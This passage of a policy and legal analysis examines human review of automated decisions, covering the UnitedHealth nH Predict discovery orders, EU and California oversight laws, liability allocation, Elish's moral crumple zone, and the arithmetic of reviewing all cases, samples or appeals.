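In the Air Canada case, a screenshot showed the chatbot's wrong answer. When a company says that its employees made the decision, the evidence is harder to obtain because most of it is in the company's files. UnitedHealth asked to limit discovery at first to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in September 2025 and allowed discovery on the whole proposed class.

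A second order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), requires UnitedHealth to produce documents including its policies and training materials for nursing-facility claims, records on whether nH Predict was designed to replace physicians' decisions, and the savings it expected on nursing-facility care when it bought naviHealth. The company must also produce records about how it evaluates, pays and disciplines the staff who recommend how much care to cover, the files of its internal AI Review Board, and contact details for the people who handled 300 class members' cases.

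Elkins did not require the company to hand over the tool's source code, data or rules. That makes sense in a dispute about who made the decisions. The code might show why nH Predict estimated 17 days of care for a patient, but employees' bonuses and disciplinary warnings are better evidence of whether they were free to approve more.

The documents must go back to January 2017, two and a half years before UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict. A US Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and the tool in 2019. That doesn't prove the software caused the increase, since naviHealth may have brought other changes too. Records from before and after could show whether managers also changed the instructions or rewards they gave reviewers.

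The same kind of record can help either side, depending on what it contains:

| Record | Helps the company if it shows | Helps the claimant if it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Enough time to read the file, and more for harder cases | A few seconds per case, whatever the difficulty |
| Override log | Reasoned changes both for and against the customer | Almost no changes, or changes only in the company's favour |
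| Staff targets | Rewards for correct decisions | Rewards for speed or for agreeing with the software |
| Case notes | Facts the reviewer found outside the software | The same stock phrases in every file |
| Letters to customers | Which decisions involved the software | A promise of human judgement that reviewers did not keep |

Average review times can hide large differences between claims. A reviewer in the claims office could spend one minute on each of 180 claims and 12 minutes on each of the other 20, and still average 2.1 minutes. The office would have good evidence of real review for those 20 customers, but much weaker evidence for the other 180. A log of individual times would show the difference, though it can't prove that a reviewer was reading, because a file might have been left open over lunch.

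Staff targets may be harder for a company to explain away. According to Potter, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected, and employees who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, an employee could allow one patient a longer stay but would have to shorten someone else's to compensate. A physician's signature on each denial would be weak evidence of independent judgement if the people advising the physician worked under such a target.

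Missing records have different consequences in different courts. Uber lost its Dutch case partly because it could not show what its risk team had done for three of the drivers. In an American lawsuit the plaintiff normally has to prove the case, so the missing letters helped Cigna against three people who had no evidence to rebut its medical officer's statement. UnitedHealth similarly kept its policies for rehabilitation hospitals out of the case with a statement that naviHealth did not use nH Predict there, and the plaintiffs could not contradict it. A company that can identify exactly which decisions involved its software can therefore narrow a lawsuit considerably.

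Keeping no records is also risky, because the company then depends on what its reviewers remember, and their testimony may hurt it more than a log would have. Collecting old files can be a burden too. UnitedHealth missed the court's first deadline and needed another month because of the volume of data and the difficulty of finding records going back nearly nine years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*.

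Companies can sometimes withhold their own tests from plaintiffs. On 1 June 2026, Lin ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, Law360 reported. But a company generally can't withhold privileged tests and also rely on them at trial to show that its software is fair. If it uses test results in its defence, it has to show the plaintiffs the unfavourable ones too.

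## Laws that prescribe the reviewer's role, and who pays when it fails

In most of the cases so far, a court had to judge whether a reviewer had done enough under laws that hardly describe the reviewer's job. Legislators in Europe and California have since written parts of that job into statute. Their laws specify who must check a decision, when, and with what powers, though none sets a minimum time per case.

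### The AI Act divides the job in two

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies its oversight rules to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists some of them, including software for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, and pricing life or health insurance. It doesn't appear to include software that settles household insurance claims. Annex I covers products such as medical devices. The act generally leaves out programs that only follow rules written by people, so a scheme like Robodebt probably wouldn't be covered.

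Article 14 mainly places duties on the provider, the company that builds or sells the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias.

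This last requirement may achieve little. On-screen reminders to verify made no difference in Skitka's experiment. Automation bias also depends on workload, which the provider doesn't control. A provider can train an insurer's reviewers and put a warning on every screen without knowing that the insurer will give them two minutes per case.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). "Support" could arguably include enough time. But the article also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, and a company with too few reviewers would surely cite that freedom.

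Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. A benefits agency with no staff to process claims by hand would find it very hard to suspend its system.

The act's strictest rules on human review apply to systems that identify people remotely, for instance from their faces. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it, unless national or EU law treats this as disproportionate in policing, migration or asylum. Two sign-offs would not meet this requirement if the second person simply accepted the first person's decision.

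Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a signature also doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if the person signing cannot in fact overturn the output, Bauer (2026) reports in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, sees a deeper difficulty in enforcement. The act requires a capability, but a regulator can most easily observe procedure, such as whether the deployer appointed someone and sent them on a course.

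None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Its stated reasons include late technical standards and unfinished national arrangements. It did not change Articles 14 and 26.

Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments also exempt high-risk systems already on the market before the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that installs credit-scoring software in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without having to meet Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

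The EU also weakened a general duty to train staff to use AI. Companies must now help employees develop their knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Reviewers of high-risk systems will still need the competence and training that Article 26 requires.

### A human decision before a driver loses an account

Ride-hailing and delivery companies face more specific rules. Article 10 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, known as the Platform Work Directive, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. That includes temporary suspensions like those in the Dutch regulator's case against Uber.

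Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems and give them the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline these people for doing that job. This protection addresses a fear that discouraged Poland's counsellors from overriding the profiling software. It will be difficult to enforce against a manager who never mentions overrides but discourages them by setting a target for cases closed.

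Article 11 lets workers ask for an explanation of a decision and request a review of it. The platform must then give a precise and reasoned reply within two weeks. These duties apply to systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, so a platform can't avoid them by having an employee sign off on the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, doesn't cover decisions with real human involvement.

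EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. In August, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) described progress across the EU as slow. The main provisions of the Czech draft law were due to take effect on 1 January 2027, a month late. Internet Policy Review's *A window of opportunity at risk* notes that the directive sets minimum standards and leaves implementation largely to national governments. Countries may therefore differ on what counts as a human decision, at least until the EU's Court of Justice rules on it.

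### Doctors and managers in California

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers the kind of review at issue in the lawsuit against Cigna. It bars health plans and insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the patient's individual circumstances.

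If a doctor signs a refusal without opening the file, the plan would therefore breach the statute, whatever it had promised its customers. The law does not restrict automatic approvals, so a plan can save its doctors' time for refusals. State regulators enforce the law. It offers little to patients like Gene Lokken because federal rules override state law on Medicare Advantage coverage.

California's governor signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on one must direct a person to corroborate the result, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. This gives the reviewer a veto, but the law doesn't require the reviewer to have any particular training or seniority.

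The law requires much less where evidence is concerned, and the reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data the system used to produce it. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a picker whose scanner was idle for 110 minutes. The reviewer opens the scanner log, sees the same gap and confirms the recommendation. The picker had spent that time helping an injured colleague. A supervisor could have explained this, but the log did not record it.

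The California statute lists evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews only as examples of what a reviewer may use. CDF Labor Law (2026), a law firm, tells employers that the reviewer will need to consult these sources, which would be good practice but is not what the statute says. A California Legislature analysis from June says an earlier version required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation" and compile evidence, but the final law omits those words.

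SB 947 also does not define when reliance on a system becomes "primary". Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* raised the same problem with an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2025. Under SB 947, once someone has shown that an automated system was used in the decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer without records of its reviews will struggle to do that.

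SB 947 sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that Amazon dismissed roughly 300 people for inefficiency at one Baltimore warehouse between August 2017 and September 2018. An employer that broke the law once for each of 300 dismissals would owe $150,000. Employees can't sue under the law themselves, so the employer would pay only if the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor took up the case.

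Colorado's 2024 AI Act entitled people to appeal adverse decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed the act before it took effect and have been reworking it since, so companies in Colorado can't rely on the 2024 text to determine their current obligations.

| Law | Who must act, and when | Powers and support | What a signature alone achieves |
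|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | People assigned by the deployer, while a high-risk system is in use | Competence, training, authority and support; ability to override and stop | Does not take the system out of the high-risk class |
| Platform Work Directive | A person, before an account is suspended or closed; a reviewer on request | Competence, training, authority to override and protection from dismissal | Does not remove the platform's duties |
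| SB 1120 | A licensed clinician, before a plan refuses, delays or changes care as medically unnecessary | Competence in the clinical issue | Breaks the law if the clinician ignored the patient's records |
| SB 947 | A person chosen by the employer, before it uses the output to discipline or dismiss | A veto, but no required training | Not enough, though a check against the system's own data may be |

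In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein distinguishes laws that treat the human as a final decision-maker from those that treat them as a system operator. SB 1120 seems to belong to the first kind and the AI Act to the second. Goldenfein argues that oversight rules also serve as a management tool for distributing liability, and thinks studies consistently show that oversight doesn't improve performance. The knee-scan experiment is a clear exception, but the argument about liability doesn't depend on that claim.

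### One wrong refusal

Suppose a provider's software misreads a repair bill, the insurer that deployed it refuses the claim, and a reviewer approves the refusal. The customer's contract is with the insurer, so the insurer normally has to pay the claim and any compensation. It can't avoid liability by blaming the software, as Air Canada found. The insurer may then try to recover the money from the provider, and whether it succeeds depends largely on their contract.

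Software contracts commonly cap the provider's liability, often at about one year's fees. If a software fault affects 1,000 insurance claims and each costs the insurer €3,000 in compensation, legal fees and rework, the total is €3 million on top of the claims it owed anyway. If the annual fees are €200,000 and the cap is the same amount, the insurer recovers less than 7 percent of that total. An indemnity, a promise to reimburse specified losses, may help, but many cover only certain legal claims, such as those for copyright infringement.

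A contract can also require the buyer to have a qualified person check every output. The insurer may have agreed to this without much thought because it already had reviewers. When the refusals turn out to be wrong, the provider can argue that the insurer caused the loss by not checking them. Under the AI Act, the provider's instructions can similarly specify oversight measures for the deployer, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow those instructions. An organisation whose review is only token can therefore lose its claim against the supplier as well as its defence against its own customer.

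Bauer models how much a provider would need to promise to pay a customer for a failure. If the failure costs the customer *v*, and the customer can prove the failure with probability *θ*, a promised payment *L* makes up for the loss on average only if *θL* ≥ *v*. A company that could lose €100,000 and could prove the failure half the time needs a promise of at least €200,000. The provider may not have that much money. English courts also refuse to enforce an agreed payment that is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects.

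In Bauer's model, proof becomes harder when the same underlying AI model produces and checks the work, because the checker may share the mistake. Bauer's model uses numbers chosen to fit legal sources, not estimated from contracts. Bauer knows of no court that has yet treated keeping capable human reviewers as an interest that would justify a larger payment.

### When the injured person has no contract

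Someone harmed by a system they didn't buy usually has to show negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. American courts sometimes use Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Knight Capital bore most of its own loss, but the case illustrates the formula. If a second technician's check had cost $100, it would have paid for itself even if it prevented a $460 million loss only once in 4.6 million installations.

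The formula is harder to apply to a reviewer. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, gives the example of software that finds tumours by patterns invisible to people. No amount of effort would let a doctor verify its answer, so *B* is practically infinite and the doctor has not been negligent. Htin would instead require the deployer to design the reviewer's role around human abilities and train people for the system's failures, and require the provider to demonstrate that its system was robust.

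Htin expects a breach to be "mathematically evident" when a deployer skips these steps to save money. That is optimistic, because somebody still has to estimate *P*, and an organisation that has never measured how often its reviewers miss errors has no figure for it. Checking is also sometimes possible, as the clinicians in the knee experiment showed.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive removes the need to prove carelessness in some cases. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. The claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the damage. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Htin's summary of this presumption omits the second condition.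 The manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

A third party's mistake, such as a human reviewer's, doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes the injured person. If defective diagnostic software and a careless radiologist together harm a patient, the patient can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which may then seek a contribution from the hospital.

But the directive covers only death, injury, property damage and data loss, so an applicant wrongly refused a loan, a job or an insurance payment cannot claim under it for purely financial loss. In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove negligence for a wider range of harm, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Most people harmed by the decisions discussed here must therefore rely on contract, discrimination, data protection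 or national negligence law.

Insurance may not cover the remaining loss either. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. These clauses don't apply to every kind of automated decision, and general liability policies rarely cover a wrongly refused loan. That risk falls under professional or directors' liability insurance. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion for those policies that covers any use of AI. A company can't assume that such an exclusion applies only to systems that run without human supervision.

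Htin hopes that insurers will improve oversight by charging less to companies that take precautions and by collecting data on failures, but an insurer that excludes the risk does neither. In Bauer's model, a deep and lasting withdrawal of cover would also make courts less willing to enforce large promises by providers, even after cover returned. This is speculative, but it is certain enough that without insurance, a small provider's promise is worth only what the provider itself can pay.

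Reviewers seldom have to compensate the customer themselves, because employers are generally liable for their employees' mistakes at work. But reviewers can lose their job or licence or, in rare cases, go to prison.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest human in a highly automated system can become a "moral crumple zone" who "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities", as quoted by SmarterArticles. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here the human takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

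One of Elish's examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators believed that a valve had closed because a light on their panel had gone out. The light showed only whether the system had sent the command to close the valve, and the valve was stuck open. What followed was easy to describe as operator error because the operators had made the visible mistakes and the panel's designers were not present.

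The argument is that the person blamed had little real control, and that blaming them spared others who had more. A case can support one of these claims without the other.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over when necessary. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian and kept changing its prediction of where she was going.

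Uber had come to rely more on Vasquez by disabling the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and by cutting the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, identified Vasquez's distraction by her personal phone as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety procedures, its poor supervision of drivers and its failure to address their growing complacency.

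Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but in 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

Htin considers Vasquez a "liability sponge" for the failures of the system's design. The criminal cases fit that description well, because the only person punished was the one with the least say over how the car worked. However, Uber did pay in the civil settlement, and investigators documented its failures.

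The claim that Vasquez had no control is harder to defend, because the car had a brake pedal and a steering wheel, and the police concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. A television show was streaming on the phone, though Vasquez's lawyers said their client was only listening to it and had been looking at work messages. Htin attributes the distraction to the way attention fades during passive monitoring, which Bainbridge also described. Uber should have expected such lapses for that reason and kept a second person in the car, but the effect doesn't fully excuse the driver, because streaming a video is different from losing attention while monitoring.

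### Lawyers who sign invented cases

The first part of Elish's argument applies much less well to lawyers sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system invented. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research and cited non-existent cases in a court filing. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without checking the cases. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using AI, but both lawyers had stood by the cases after the court questioned whether they existed.

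LoDuca was in a reviewer's position, since his signature was supposed to vouch for somebody else's work. Unlike the reviewers in the claims office, he could have found the errors in minutes by looking up the cases in a legal database. He also had the authority to refuse to sign.

Courts do not always penalize the person closest to the error. In 2025 two US law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, submitted a brief in which about nine of 27 citations were wrong. A lawyer at one firm had used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at the other without telling them, and nobody at either firm checked the citations. The court's special master, Michael Wilner, ordered the firms to pay about $31,100 and declined to punish any individual lawyer. England's High Court said the same year that the leaders of legal practices must take practical measures to prevent such errors.

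Datoo, who co-chairs the technology and law committee of the Law Society of England and Wales, nevertheless warns that lawyers could become a "fuse", the part designed to fail when a system is overloaded. Paralegals, outside suppliers and AI tools may each do part of a case, but the court still looks for one person's signature. In the recent case *Mazur*, the Court of Appeal allowed unauthorised staff to carry out litigation tasks for an authorised lawyer, provided that the lawyer kept responsibility and arranged proper supervision and control. The court left regulators to determine how much checking that requires.

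### The duty to check

Professionals can reasonably reply to Elish that they accept a duty to check. A lawyer or doctor is licensed to do work that others may not, and clients pay partly for that person to take responsibility for the result. If lawyers could blame the software for an invented case, their signatures would give the court no assurance. According to Datoo, courts treat the origin of the error as irrelevant because the lawyer presented it to them.

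That reply is strong when the professional can obtain the evidence, has time to examine it and can refuse to sign. It is much weaker for a claims reviewer who has two minutes, no repair bill and a target to meet, and who never held a licence. An employer can't create a professional duty just by adding "assess each claim" to a job description.

The doctors who allegedly spent 1.2 seconds on each Cigna refusal would fall somewhere in between. They had licences and could have insisted on opening the files, though this might have hurt their careers. But whoever set that pace could have known before the first refusal that it left no time for a proper review. Holding the doctors to their duty doesn't rule out holding the company responsible for the pace, and if only the doctors were penalised, the company would have little reason to change it.

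## Whether to review every case, a sample, or only appeals

An organisation with too few reviewers to check every decision properly can have them check only certain kinds of case, a random sample, or the decisions people appeal against. Reviewers can add more errors than they remove, so more review can make decisions worse even when it costs nothing.

### When review adds errors

With *e*, *d* and *f* as in the knee-scan calculation (the system's error rate, the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and the share of correct outputs that they spoil), the error rate after review is *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. This is lower than *e* only if *ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*, or

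*e* > *f*/(*d* + *f*).

Suppose a benefits office's reviewers catch half of the errors and wrongly change 2 percent of the correct outputs. Reviewing every case then reduces errors only if the software's error rate is above 0.02/0.52, or about 3.8 percent. If the software gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, the reviewers correct 25 errors and introduce 19 new ones, which leaves 44. At 12 minutes a case, the office spends 200 hours to reduce the total by six. If the software gets only 10 cases wrong, the reviewers correct five errors and introduce about 20, so the total rises from 10 to about 25.

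Experiments show a similar pattern. Wilson and colleagues cite Vaccaro and others' survey of over a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks. Combining the two lowered performance where the AI was better than the people and raised it where it wasn't.

A manager can't fix this by telling reviewers to be more suspicious. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as signal detection, a theory that distinguishes how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how readily they call an output wrong. The standard measure of ability is Φ⁻¹(*d*) − Φ⁻¹(*f*), where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For the benefits office it is about 2.05. If the reviewers become suspicious enough to catch 80 percent of errors, but no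 better at judging, they will also change about 11 percent of correct outputs, and the original 50 errors will become 117. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that a test that counts only the errors people catch rewards suspicion, and recommends mixing true but surprising statements in with the errors.

The break-even point can also change when the software improves. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), a study of face recognition, found that stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but that the share of the remaining ones that reviewers caught fell by more than half at the strictest setting. If *d* fell from 50 to 25 percent in the benefits office, the break-even point would rise to 7.4 percent while the error rate was falling. Untrained reviewers still significantly reduced false matches under a range of settings, so the formula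 is not a reason to reject review in general.

### Reviewing only refusals

The formula counts all errors equally. Suppose the benefits software approves 800 of 1,000 applications and refuses 200. It makes ten errors, eight of them wrong refusals, and a wrong refusal does five times as much harm as a wrong approval. The reviewers are as good as before.

| Arrangement | Wrong refusals | Wrong approvals | Total harm |
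|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No review | 8 | 2 | 42 |
| Review all 1,000 | 20 | 5 | 105 |
| Review the 200 refusals | 4 | 6 | 26 |

Reviewing only the refusals leaves the number of errors almost unchanged but cuts the harm by nearly 40 percent. Reviewers who see only refusals can't add new refusals, while those who see every case wrongly refuse 16 people whom the software had correctly approved.

If a wrong refusal is *r* times as harmful as a wrong approval, reviewing refusals is worthwhile when the share of refusals that are wrong exceeds *f*/(*rd* + *f*). Raising *r* from 1 to 5 lowers this break-even share from 3.8 to 0.8 percent. California's SB 1120, which requires a clinician only for refusals, fits this reasoning. The value of *r* is a moral and political choice, though, and a lender worried about bad loans may choose a very different value than its applicants would.

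The choice also depends on reviewers' time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long it is worth checking work drafted by AI. If an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, but 600 to deal with if missed, checking stops being worthwhile when fewer than about 0.85 percent of drafts are wrong. The model leaves out correct work that reviewers spoil, so the real threshold would be higher. The results also suggest that an office unsure of its error rate should assume a high one. At high enough error rates, a worker who thinks the software is ten times as accurate as it is loses 33.5 minutes per task, while one who makes the opposite mistake loses only seven.

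### Sending reviewers the doubtful cases

Many systems give each output a confidence score. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) proposes two thresholds for this score. The software accepts or rejects the clear cases and sends those between the thresholds to a person. Suppose the software makes ten errors in 1,000 cases, eight of them among 100 uncertain cases. Reviewing those 100 corrects four errors and creates about two, which reduces the total from ten to eight. Reviewing the other 900 as well would correct one more error but create 18 new ones.

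Choosing cases for review by the software's reported confidence works only if that confidence is low when the software is wrong. A program running on last year's policy terms may be wrong about every claim and still report high confidence. In Britain, the people it rejects without review have also received automated decisions, like the ICO's red-rated job candidates.

American states face this choice with food assistance. From October 2027 they must pay part of the benefits if overpayments and underpayments reach 6 percent of the total, and they lack the staff to double-check every case. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated ways of choosing cases to check before payment. A statistical risk score can rank whole cases, while a language model could flag specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. In the simulations, flags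 alone brought 19 of 27 jurisdictions below 6 percent, risk scores alone 25, and the two together 26. Where risk scores alone and the combination both got below 6 percent, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time.

The flagging tool is hypothetical, and Chohlas-Wood assumed that it would catch 80 percent of the errors visible in the file. The tool could not catch income from a job the applicant never mentioned. The simulated reviewers never introduce an error into a correct case, so *f* is zero and more review can only help. The official error rate comes from a random sample of households that receive benefits, so it excludes families who were wrongly refused, and a state could meet the target while still turning away people who qualify.

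### Green's case against relying on reviewers

All these calculations need values for *e*, *d* and *f*, but governments often require human oversight without measuring any of them. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Twenty of them restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasized officials' discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining it.

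Green argues that most evidence shows people can't do what these policies expect, and that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look safe and shifting blame from the leaders who adopted the systems to frontline staff. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then the court's concerns about errors and due process return. Green argues that an agency that wouldn't trust a system without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

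Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before deploying it. An agency would have to show that the use is acceptable at all, since accurate review can't make up for a system that violates people's rights. It would also have to show that the algorithm is trustworthy and suits that kind of decision. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would have to demonstrate that they can do so, through experiments with laypeople and then with practitioners. The agency would publish this evidence and wait for approval from the public or an elected body, much as city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

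The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad. The clinicians in the knee-scan experiment did it, and so did the child-welfare call workers in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). When the workers were shown miscalculated risk scores, their decisions fitted the correct scores, which they hadn't seen, better than the wrong ones, apparently because they had other information about the families. Green acknowledges this evidence, and the demand for proof still holds because success elsewhere doesn't show what an agency's own reviewers can do. Experiments before launch would probably have the same unrealistic error rates as most laboratory studies. Green also wants agencies to keep monitoring reviewers after launch, which would help.

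### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

A legislator might want a person involved even if that makes decisions less accurate. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles for that person, including giving reasons, protecting the dignity of those affected, taking responsibility and slowing the process down.

On dignity, Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgement can provide individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits without generalising from earlier ones. Huq (2020) finds in *A Right to a Human Decision* that arguments from accuracy, participation and reason-giving don't justify a general right to a human decision. Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, and points out that preferring human decisions can produce worse results. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave in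 to community pressure and dropped a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes, and the human decisions that replaced it had a far lower hit rate.

Even if Binns is right, the argument doesn't support token review. Someone whose file gets a five-second glance is shown no more respect than someone refused by software, and may also have been misled. An appeal can include a conversation with an official who can change the outcome, which would serve dignity better than a silent check of the file.

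Unforeseen cases are a stronger reason for review before the decision. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of a treatment assuming that blood transfusions are available. If the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, only a reviewer who knows this, such as the patient's doctor, can correct the estimate.

Accountability requires somebody to answer for the decision, but that person need not be the reviewer. Under Green's proposal, the leaders who justified the system in public would answer for it, and they have far more control than the reviewer over how it works.

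### Full automation with a right to appeal

An organisation could therefore reasonably let software make some decisions alone. Green recommends relying mainly or solely on the algorithm where discretion matters little and the algorithm is trustworthy, and warns that too much human involvement could make these decisions worse. British law allows many solely automated decisions if the people affected get the Article 22C safeguards.

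If an agency reviews only appeals, people who don't appeal get no help. Suppose its software wrongly refuses payments to 500 people, and one in ten of them appeals. Even if the agency decides every appeal correctly, it corrects 50 refusals and leaves 450 people without their money. Reviewers who caught half of the errors would correct 250 refusals, and appeals could match that only if half of the 500 people appealed. At the 0.2 percent appeal rate alleged in the Lokken case, only one of the 500 would appeal.

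Clear notices and reasons should raise the number of appeals, but Green notes that many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for a review, and that a review may come too late to prevent the harm. People also don't appeal when they are wrongly approved.

Appeals do direct reviewers to cases where errors are more likely. If 1 percent of the 9,500 people who were rightly refused also appeal, the agency receives 145 appeals, and more than a third of them are justified. That share is far above any of the break-even points so far. Appellants can also supply evidence that the software never had.

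### What a sample can find

The agency could also re-examine a random sample of 300 refusals. It would expect to find 15 wrong ones, from which it could estimate that between about 3 and 8 percent of all refusals are wrong. If reviewers spend an hour on each sampled or appealed case and always reach the right answer, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Cases reviewed | Hours | Wrong refusals corrected |
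|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every refusal, 12 minutes each | 10,000 | 2,000 | 250 |
| Appeals only | 145 | 145 | 50 |
| Random sample | 300 | 300 | 15 |

Full review overturns the most wrong refusals, but it also creates 190 wrong approvals. Reviewing only appeals overturns the most per hour. A sample finds only 15 wrong refusals, but these can reveal a shared cause that helps the agency find many more. If nine of them happened because the software read weekly pay as monthly, the agency can search its records for the same mistake and expect to find about 300 wrong refusals, more than full review would have overturned. Individual caseworkers' mistakes are too scattered to find this way.

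A sample can easily miss a fault that affects few people. If the software mishandles one refusal in 1,000, a sample of 300 refusals will include none of the mishandled ones about three times in four, whereas full review gives each person affected an even chance of having the mistake caught. The agency can partly make up for this by sampling more heavily from small groups it has reason to worry about.

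Sampling can also show when it is safe to stop checking everything. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below a given threshold, an organisation needs the number of consecutive error-free checks to be roughly three divided by that threshold. For Lijo's threshold of 0.85 percent, that means 352 drafts of the same kind of work.

An organisation can combine these arrangements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends choosing by stakes, with a person involved in each decision that exceeds a certain value or affects vulnerable people. A benefits agency could have a caseworker decide every refusal that would leave a household without income, review a sample of the rest each week, and let anyone appeal. When an appeal succeeds, the agency should look for other people with the same problem, which Robodebt's officials failed to do.

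## How to design a review role that works

An organisation that has chosen which decisions people will review still has to create a job in which they can do it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a reviewer is effective at reducing risk only under four conditions:

- *Causal power*: the reviewer can really change the outcome.
- *Epistemic access*: the reviewer knows enough about the case and the system to recognise a problem and choose a remedy.
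- *Self-control*: the reviewer can pay attention, make a decision and carry it out, which exhaustion or hours of monotony can prevent.
- *Fitting intentions*: the reviewer wants to prevent harm, and has no stronger reason to do something else, such as clear the queue.

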